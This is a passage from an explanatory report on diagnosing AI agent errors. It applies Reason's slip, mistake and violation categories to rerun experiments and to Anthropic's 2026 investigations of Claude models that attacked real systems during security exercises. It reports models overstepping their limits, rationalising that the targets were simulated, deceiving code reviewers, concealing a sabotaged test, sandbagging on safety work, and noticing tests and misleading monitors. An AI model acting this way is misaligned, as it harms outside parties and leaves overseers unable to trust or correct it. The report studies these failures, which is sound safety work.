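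Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are probably rationalisations. Their results are good evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive, because a model could have a tendency to avoid deletion that affects its choice without appearing in its reasoning. Removing a sentence would leave that tendency in place. Removing the threat of deletion from the scenario would test the motive more directly. The results also come from older models, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests.

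Stated reasons do sometimes affect what a model chooses. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that adding reasoning that prioritized protecting a particular subject made models more likely to choose to protect it. Letting models think for longer did not reliably have this effect, so the content of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length.

The source of an added sentence can also change the result. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they had written or copied from another model had little effect on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced during resampling had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Models seem to ignore or override text they would not have written, so experiments that add mistakes to a model's reasoning,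 such as those by Lanham and colleagues, may underestimate how much the model relies on that reasoning if it would not have made those mistakes itself.

Sometimes an influence builds up across an agent's reasoning instead of entering at a single sentence. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that had been influenced by a hint but never mentioned it, and gave the opening part to a model that had not seen the hint. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. If the settings file influenced the agent in this way over forty steps, an investigator might not find any single step in the log where the agent went wrong.

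### Would it happen again?

The simplest experiment is to rerun the agent without changing anything. If the deletion was a chance slip, the agent should clear the right folder in most reruns. If it was a mistake from a stable habit of trusting settings files, the agent should usually delete /build again.

Suppose a chance slip would recur in 2% of reruns and a mistake in 70%. Twenty reruns would be enough to tell them apart, because the slip would have less than a 1% chance of recurring three or more times, while the mistake would almost certainly recur that often.

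Twenty reruns without an error are not enough to show that the error is very rare. An error that occurs in 14% of runs would still be absent from all 20 about 5% of the time. Investigators also see rare mistakes more often than you might expect, because they look at the runs that went wrong. If an agent does a job 10,000 times, a mistake with a one-in-a-thousand chance will happen about ten times, and most reruns will not repeat it.

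A more basic difficulty is that human slips are not random. Reason's diarists slipped mostly during practised activities, and Clark could produce slips on purpose, so a person may well repeat a slip in the same situation.

An agent could have similar habits. If it has seen thousands of commands that delete a top-level /build folder, it might plan to delete /tmp/build and still write /build in most reruns. Mistakes can also be inconsistent. An agent that is unsure which folder the developer meant might choose /build in one run and /tmp/build in the next nine.

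| | Seldom happens again | Usually happens again |
|---|---|---|
| The action departs from the plan | Chance slip | Slip caused by a habit |
| The plan is wrong | Mistake in a plan that varies | Mistake in a stable plan |

Repetition shows which column an error belongs in, but Reason's categories depend on the row. Restarting the agent from different points can help identify the row. Suppose the agent wrote "I'll delete /tmp/build" and then deleted /build. If it usually deletes /build when restarted after that sentence, the problem probably arises between the written plan and the action. It could be a habitual slip, or the plan may not have been guiding the action. If the agent then sees that /tmp/build is still full and immediately says it used the wrong path, a slip becomes more likely.

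How often an error recurs can depend heavily on where the reruns start. In the secret-number game, Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs from the beginning. Singh and colleagues also restarted it after the first paragraph of one cheating run. That paragraph discussed the rules and set-up of the task, and the model cheated in 25 of 29 reruns. The cheating looks like a fluke at the first rate and a settled course of action at the second, so an investigator who reports how often an error recurs should also report where the reruns began.

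### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of a model's error is consistent. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on a question and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from a consistent tendency towards the wrong result, and variance comes from differences between runs:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

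The calculation is easiest when there is only one way to go wrong. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent deletes /build instead of /tmp/build. If we write the right outcome as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), the average outcome is (1 − p, p). The error is the average squared distance from the right outcome, which is 2p. Bias² is the squared distance between the average outcome and the right one, which is 2p². The variance is the error minus bias², or 2p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of 1 − p.

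An agent that deletes /build in 2% of runs therefore has an incoherence of 98%, and one that does so in 70% of runs has an incoherence of 30%. When only one error is possible, incoherence is just 100% minus the error rate, so it adds no information. It is more useful when an agent can fail in several ways. If the agent deletes /build in half of its runs and all of /tmp in the other half, it is wrong every time, but its incoherence is 25% because it does not always make the same error.

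Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same task, which had similar success rates. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now old. If the pattern holds for current agents, an error at the end of a forty-step run may often not recur when the task is rerun.

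Incoherence alone would not make an error a slip, because Hägele and colleagues measured outcomes. An agent that forms a different bad plan each time counts as incoherent, just like one that carries out a good plan badly. Liu and colleagues found very few slips in agents' records of puzzle games. Both findings could hold if agents' plans vary a lot between runs while their actions usually follow the plan, but nobody has tested this on the same models and tasks.

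Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear right answers, however, and they make an exception for models trained towards a badly specified goal, where they worry that consistent errors would dominate.

### Comparing matched tasks

Some causes are visible only across many runs. For example, a developer might notice that an agent often gives up on promising solutions when it helps with safety research. Any one of these runs could be an honest failure, so the developer needs to check whether the agent does worse on safety research than on similar work on other topics.

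To test why an agent acted, the developer could give it matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. Suppose the agent completes 10% of the graded items when the prompt presents the work as safety research, and 16% when it presents the work as research to make AI more capable. If another model shows no such gap on the same tasks, the safety versions are probably not inherently harder.

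A single failure would reveal almost nothing about its cause. Out of every 100 items, this agent fails 90 under the safety framing and would probably have failed 84 without it. If the framing never helps, it causes about 6 of the 90 failures, or 7%. As with the planted hints, the comparison does not show which ones. A gap of this size is also easy to miss in a small sample. With 250 independent items under each framing, it would be only about twice its standard error, the amount such a gap typically varies by chance.

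The comparison would show that the framing mattered but not why. If the agent knew it was supposed to do its best and deliberately did worse work, it committed a violation. If doubts about the research made it give up sooner without deciding to, Reason's label is harder to apply. A natural next test would be to explain the purpose of the research and its safeguards, then see whether the gap closes.

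An operator could use the same approach for /build. Suppose similar agents delete a protected folder in 4% of runs when the disk is nearly full and in 1% when it has room. The lack of space would then account for about three-quarters of the deletions on nearly full disks. That would be a good reason to suspect it was the cause in this case, even if the agent never mentioned space in its reasoning.

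### When the tests mislead

An edit often changes more than the investigator intended. When Singh and colleagues presented the secret-number task as a casual game rather than a serious assessment, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 56.5% of runs, down from 76.8%. But the model also became more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating and hid part of the intended edit's effect. In the /build case, a note about the two folders is meant to test for a false belief, but it might also prevent slips by making the agent more careful with every path.

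Singh and colleagues suggest making the same change in several different ways and reading the new reasoning after each edit. Reading the reasoning means partly relying on the agent's account again, which the tests were supposed to avoid. This approach will also work less well for models whose reasoning reveals less.

Investigators also have no known correct answer to check their conclusions against, so *Model Incrimination* looks for agreement between independent experiments. In one example from Singh and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took an easy maths test and found a note in which an earlier copy of itself explained that it had made the test easy to stop anyone from assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers asked whether anything seemed suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

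R1 seemed to understand the question, because it concealed the change in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier copy had made it for fun. When the note came from a human developer, the rate of concealment fell from 46.9% to 7.4%. Repeatedly removing sentences about the earlier copy from R1's reasoning lowered the rate to 33.0%. Both results suggest that R1 concealed the change to be consistent with its earlier self, although the effects differ greatly in size. Their agreement is less convincing if the experiments share a weakness, such as an LLM judge that makes the same error in both.

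Researchers can check whether a method finds the real cause of a model's behaviour by trying it on models with known, planted faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, that it does not admit to when asked. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on a narrow subject leaves marks in its internal activity that simple tools can detect. Planted behaviours may therefore be easier to find than natural ones. They are also lasting tendencies, so they can't show whether a method would recognise a single slip.

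A model may behave differently if it notices the test. In the investor-email experiment, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and its behaviour was nearly the same when it did. The newer Kimi K2.6 may be harder to test, since The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that it scored 60% on a measure of recognising test scenarios and adjusting its responses. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic describes an incident in which a model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

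All of these tests require investigators to recreate the original situation, using the full message history and a copy of the files from before the error. If the agent used a live website or database, it may have changed since, and a language model imitating it may not give the same replies. In the /build case, the deletion destroyed the only copy of the past releases, so the operator can't restore the folder. If the agent looked inside the folder before deleting it, a rerun with an empty folder or invented files might turn out differently.

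## Why were real incidents first called operational failures and later misalignment?

In July and September 2026, Anthropic gave different explanations for why several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. In July, it treated the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. By September, its researchers had questioned and rerun the models from many points in the trajectories, and that reasoning looked much less trustworthy.

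### The July explanation

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access but did not limit where they could search. A misconfiguration gave them internet access anyway.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 runs:

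- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system.

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it added that the line between the two was not perfectly sharp. The models had pursued only the task they had been given. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target alone would not have shown that a model had left the exercise. Mythos 5 had also repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic reported this as the model's belief. In the terms of Shah and colleagues, a model that unknowingly causes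 harm has made a mistake, and the people who set up the exercise have the most to fix.

Some of the evidence in the July post already suggested misalignment. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed a date in 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on.

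A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established whether the models had realized they were on the real internet or had knowingly ignored the signs. An investigator using Reason's categories would need the same facts to tell a mistake from a violation.

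### What changed in September

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, withdrew the inference that the models believed what they wrote. Anthropic said that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, both forms of misalignment. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, while a reckless model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

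The operational explanation remained alongside the new one. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, and establishing that doesn't require knowing their intentions. It doesn't explain why the models attacked those systems.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

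Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and reached the real internet at about the thirtieth. To test whether it could have recognised this, Anthropic showed each tool result, without the preceding context, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. In the original run, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of actions. It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address the question for 27%.

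The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that Mythos 5 could ignore. But even if we leave out the 27% figure, Mythos 5 recognised real evidence in its reasoning only about 1.5% of the time.

A better objection is that Mythos 5 had good reason to expect a simulation, since it had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, while the fresh copies saw each result without that context. Some of the gap between 79% and 1% is therefore reasonable, but the gap becomes harder to defend as the evidence grows. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation, and each independent clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that it is on the real internet is then 56% after seven clues and 91% after ten.

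The model can avoid this conclusion by assuming a simulation complete enough to produce the same clues. Mythos 5 did something like this when automated security scanners installed its package and it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems:

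| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to publishing the package (about action 70) | Peak of about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | Around 60% |
| By action 250 | About 15% |
| After about action 870, including when it published the package | Near zero |
| After about action 1,690 | About 40%, then around 30% |

The changes at actions 870 and 1,690 coincide with compactions, when software summarizes the earlier part of a long run so that the model can continue. If a summary recorded the simulation as fact, Mythos 5 may have accepted it. But most of the decline came before the first compaction, while the model was trying to carry out its plan.

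Anthropic sees the early peak as a sign that Mythos 5 knowingly did something that might be harmful. The question could have prompted the admission, but Mythos 5 had already raised the same worry without being asked.

Acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when communicating with people. The word "private" may instead have prompted the model to confess, whatever it believed. Acknowledgements were slightly rarer just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), which is weak evidence of rationalisation.

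Mythos 5 appears to have changed its stated beliefs to fit its behaviour, most clearly in its answers to a follow-up question. When it admitted that its actions might do real harm, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance", the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated, although nothing about the environment had changed. In only 7% did it stop or limit what it was doing.

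### Did the belief make any difference?

If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it less willing to do so. Anthropic tested this by adding technical details that suggested either a real or a simulated system, then resampling from two points early in the run.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the signs of a real system increased the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. They had no clear effect on its actions, since it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without them. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

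Adding a single line had a much stronger effect. When Anthropic stated in a tool result that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, in every rerun Mythos 5 abandoned its original way of publishing the package. In 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

These two results are consistent if Mythos 5 would continue as long as it thought a target might be simulated. For example, if it would stop only when at least 95% sure that a target was real, evidence that raised its estimate from 10% to 80% would change what it wrote but not what it did. On this account, its belief affected its actions only in that it would stop once it was nearly certain the target was real.

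The line may also have worked because of its position. Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it was the last thing the model read. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, meaning that the model continues partly because it has already been doing the same thing.

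When an instruction works at first and then loses its effect, this looks like the start of a lapse. But in the original run, Mythos 5 had no such instruction to forget, because its instructions did not list any system as off limits. The closest thing was its own early remark that publishing on the real registry would not be okay.

### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One tool measured how closely the model's internal activity resembled the activity that usually comes before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the tool detected words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The difference is small, and the model could have been unsure about something other than whether the internet was real.

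Another tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns internal activity into a short text description. Its descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 explicitly called them simulated. The descriptions can also contain made-up details. Even an accurate one may be ambiguous. For example, one referred to a "real" checkout page, which could just mean that the page had loaded properly.

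The same tool found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 wrote that it was doing no harm. One description was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the tool may merely have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued.

Anthropic treats these results as weakly suggestive. It puts more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The results do fit an observation Anthropic had made before it disclosed the incidents. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that the model sometimes acted recklessly for a user's goals and that its internal activity showed awareness that this was transgressive. That finding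 came from other situations, so it cannot show what the model was aware of in this run.

### A model that stopped, but usually wouldn't have

The internal research model considered much more seriously whether the internet was real. It wrote about 50,000 tokens on the question and ran tests, but decided that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, while the model itself had judged only 31% of it to be real. In reruns of the same period, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

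The model later noticed the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping during each further ten actions, its chance of stopping would be 43% within 100 actions and about 90% within 400. If the same reasoning carried over from one decision to the next, the model could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

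Unlike Mythos 5, this model changed its behavior in response to fairly small changes in the evidence. It never stopped in replays where a fictitious name replaced the company's, but it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. When they added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

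It was also more open about its bias. When the researchers suggested that it had explained away signs that the internet was real, it at least partly agreed every time. The question was leading, so this is only modest evidence of insight. But Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about a key step in its own run.

### A model that knew the target was real

Opus 4.7 didn't think that its target was simulated. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When it had to choose between explanations, it thought the most likely one was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers.

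Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately:

| Change before the rerun | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 went on to access the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behavior, as one would expect if the model already believed this. Its behavior did change substantially when it saw evidence that it lacked permission, so its belief about permission probably helped cause what it did.

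Opus 4.7 hardly ever examined that belief in its reasoning, questioning who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When asked exactly who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company, the model always conceded that it did not. This question was also leading, but the answers suggest that the model could have worked this out if it had stopped to ask.

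In July, Opus 4.7 seemed the worst of the three models because it was the only one that continued after recognising that its target was real. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had kept writing that its target was simulated.

The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally broke its own target and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run. It also attacked real systems, which it took to be part of the exercise, but its attempts to quit are good evidence that it was not set on finding the flag no matter what. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely and considers it less worrying than the others.

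### How the incidents fit Reason's categories

All these models carried out their plans more or less as intended, so none of the attacks was mainly a slip. Whether each attack was a mistake or a violation depends on what the model knew.

| Model | What it seems to have believed | What reliably stopped it in reruns | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but had agreed to take part | A message prohibiting access | Mistake |
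| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, or a permitted way to give up | Mistake, probably kept alive by the wish to finish |
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated, or might be | A plain statement that the system was real | Between a mistake and a violation |

Opus 4.7's error is the easiest to classify. The model seems to have followed a rule that anything reachable under the target's name was part of the exercise. That rule would work in a properly sealed exercise, so applying it here was a rule-based mistake, like that of the operator in HSE's example who relied on his usual filling time after someone had changed the pipe.

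Mythos 5 is harder to classify, as a variation on the same example shows. If HSE's operator had known that the tank was full and ignored the alarms anyway, he would have committed a violation. Another operator might hear the alarm, realise that the tank may be full, and tell himself that the alarm is probably faulty because checking would delay the end of his shift. He would have a false belief, as in a mistake, but he would hold it partly because it lets him carry on.

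This operator is hard to classify using Reason's questions, because none of them covers why the actor held the beliefs behind the plan. He has not clearly committed a violation either, since he has avoided finding out whether he is breaking a rule.

The three operators should respond differently to information. Telling the honest one about the wider pipe would prevent the overflow. The one who knows the tank is full would learn nothing from being told about the pipe. The one who wants to leave would explain away a weak clue but might act on a gauge he couldn't dispute. Mythos 5 behaved most like the operator who wants to leave, because added clues did not change its actions but an unambiguous statement did.

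This does not prove that a wish to finish shaped its beliefs. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and a habit could produce similar behaviour without any such wish. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real, and it was right that those surroundings were simulated. If it carried that habit into the incident, the attack began as a rule-based mistake.

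Mythos 5 may also not have held a single belief that could be identified. Its answers changed with the wording of the question, the stage of the run and the latest compaction. Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that the relevant belief is the one that best predicts behaviour. Here the best candidate is something like "this may be treated as simulated until someone says otherwise", which differs from both the sincere belief in the July account and knowledge that the targets were real.

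Anthropic's use of the word "misalignment" does not depend on settling this. A learned habit of treating doubtful targets as simulated would count as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, even if the attack was also a mistake in Reason's sense. It is much less certain that Mythos 5's behavior qualifies under a narrower definition, which requires that the model knew it was defying its developers.

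### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Most of these results come from the company that made the models, and language models graded most of the outputs. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the effect of adding a warning, than in any single rate.

Another incident provides some independent evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during its tests in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. A mistaken claim that there was no internet therefore cannot explain these cases.

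In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this incident for AISI by recreating it in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This behaviour is closer to a violation than anything in Anthropic's account of the earlier incident. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

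XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the real AISI incident, when a reviewer found problems in the code, Mythos 5 called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to put the malicious code back, so anyone who classified the error from that message alone would have got it wrong.

METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and staff, but does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and worked only from that report.

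Newer models behave better in simulated versions of the exercises, but the reason is disputed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. It thinks better training probably helped. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI saw a similar improvement in its own tests but cannot rule out that newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

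### Repairs for a belief that suits the agent

More evidence about the situation would normally correct an agent's mistake, but not if the agent explains the evidence away. The reruns suggest that it would help to give such an agent a clear boundary that it reads just before it acts, and an acceptable way to give up. Training may help too. When Anthropic trained the final version of Mythos 5, it left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

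Monitors also need to change, because a model's rationalisation can mislead them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Guan and colleagues generally found the opposite, and removing the reasoning everywhere would be risky. The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

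Anthropic now advises its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A model that finds a working connection can conclude that the claim was false or that the connection is simulated. The instruction applies in either case, so investigators can say that a model broke it without first working out whether the model thought the internet was real.

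## Does knowing the outcome distort how agent errors are labelled?

The people who classified the Claude incidents already knew that the models had attacked real systems. Likewise, anyone who opens the /build log to find out what went wrong already knows that the team has lost its past releases, which the agent did not know when it acted. In experiments, knowing the outcome makes people think an error was easier to foresee and judge the person who made it more harshly. Some language models that grade agents or learn from past runs show related biases.

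### Hindsight bias and outcome bias in people

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of little-known events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some people read only the background, while others also read how the war ended. They all then estimated how likely each of four possible endings had been. Those told that the British won gave a British victory an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% among those not told the ending. Fischhoff gave other groups different endings to check that the effect did not depend on one ending being the most plausible.

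Woods and Cook review this research in *Perspectives on Human Error* and report that hindsight bias persists when experimenters tell people to ignore the outcome, and even when they warn them to guard against the bias. People also overestimate what others knew beforehand and misremember what they themselves expected.

Hindsight bias is well established. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it, including studies of malpractice claims and accident investigations. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, replicated it between groups and within the same people. They also found that people lowered their estimates when they were asked to judge with hindsight and then without it. Instructions may therefore have some effect, even if they don't remove the bias.

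Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. In one case from Baron and Hershey (1988), a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People judged the decision to be worse when they read that the patient died than when they read that the operation succeeded, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested whether expertise protects reviewers from being swayed by the outcome. They asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one of the two. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite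 change raised it by 28 points.

Reviewers can sometimes learn from an outcome how an agent acted. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions and checks the path before 800 of them. If 1% of the checked deletions and 10% of the unchecked ones lose data, there will be 8 losses with a check and 20 without. A reviewer who knows only that data was lost can reasonably infer that the agent probably hadn't checked. But if the log shows whether the agent checked, the loss adds no evidence about that. Outcome bias is the extra blame a reviewer assigns because of a bad outcome, despite already knowing the facts about the decision.

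### From a mistake to a violation

Woods and Cook expect people who judge an accident to overestimate what those involved knew. This is a particular problem for Reason's categories, because a violation requires that the actor knew the rule and meant to break it.

Suppose the agent in the /build case believed that /build and /tmp/build were two names for one folder, which would make the deletion a knowledge-based mistake. A reviewer who knows what the folder held may find the difference between the paths so obvious that this explanation is hard to believe. That leaves two harsher explanations, that the agent knew it was breaking the rule, which is a violation, or that it should have known, which is closer to negligence. Reason's three questions have no category for negligence, but a reviewer who thinks in those terms will probably look for someone or something to blame instead of a false belief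 to correct.

The shift doesn't have to be large to change the label. If a reviewer calls an error a violation whenever they think the agent more likely than not knew about the danger, a rise from 34% to 57%, like the one in Fischhoff's experiment, would be enough. Hindsight bias can distort the distinction Shah and colleagues draw between mistakes and misalignment in the same way, since that distinction also depends on what the system knew.

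Good outcomes also distort labels, because they hide bad decisions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed hospital admissions step by step and had AI systems recommend tests and treatments at each stage. On one hospital's cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. Many of these decisions were failures to take urgent action. On two other sets of cases, the figures were 76.2% and 39.6%. An investigator who reviewed only the runs with a wrong diagnosis would have missed all of these decisions.

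### Schemes that begin with a failed run

Some schemes for labelling agent errors use the outcome by design. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) divided each task into subtasks, such as finding a customer's reservation and then changing it. In each of 142 failed runs, it labelled the first subtask that the agent did not complete successfully. It did not count errors that the agent corrected and that did not affect the final result.

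The rule makes sense for their purpose, which was to improve the databases and tools that agents use. If an agent retrieves the wrong reservation, all its later steps may be wrong too, and labelling each of them would count one problem many times. But under this rule, how a step is classified depends on what happened afterwards. If the agent had noticed its deletion of /build and restored the folder from a backup, the same command would no longer count as a failure.

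Agents often correct their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered without help from 725 (52%) of the 1,403 errors found, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. If newer models continue to recover more often, a labelling scheme that ignores corrected errors will miss a growing share of all errors.

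Errors that the agent never corrected can also escape notice. Duan and colleagues compared 727 runs that contained at least one error:

| Errors the agent recovered from | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

About a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded, so a collection of failed runs would leave out their errors as well.

Ignoring corrected errors also changes the mix of error types, because people and agents notice some kinds of error more easily than others. The human players that Liu and colleagues studied corrected 134 of their 136 slips but only 11 of their 15 wrong beliefs. Slips made up 12% of all the human errors, but only 2 of the 92 (about 2%) that players left uncorrected. An operator who saw only the uncorrected errors would conclude that slips hardly ever happen and might see no reason to improve the deletion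 tool.

### Looking for the step that caused the failure

Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, has an even narrower target. Experts labelled a single decisive step in each of its 184 failed runs by teams of agents. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find that step, the results were close to chance.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is usually one right answer about which step caused a failure. Three experts independently read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. These figures imply that when one expert marks a step, the chance that a given colleague also marked it is slightly under half.

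Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed an early step. Another analyst, who was content for them to start by writing code, found the same step acceptable. For this reason, In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them. When they scored language models against these rankings, the models did much better than chance.

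Agreement would not rule out hindsight bias, though, because all three experts knew they were looking for the cause of a failure and could share the same bias. The ranking also does not show whether a step that everyone marked is common in successful runs.

Duan and colleagues' labels have a different weakness. Two language models proposed the errors, and three researchers then checked every proposal while able to see the models' labels and explanations. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion. Duan and colleagues don't report how often the researchers agreed before these discussions, so it is hard to tell how far the models' suggestions influenced the final labels.

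### Do language models judge by results?

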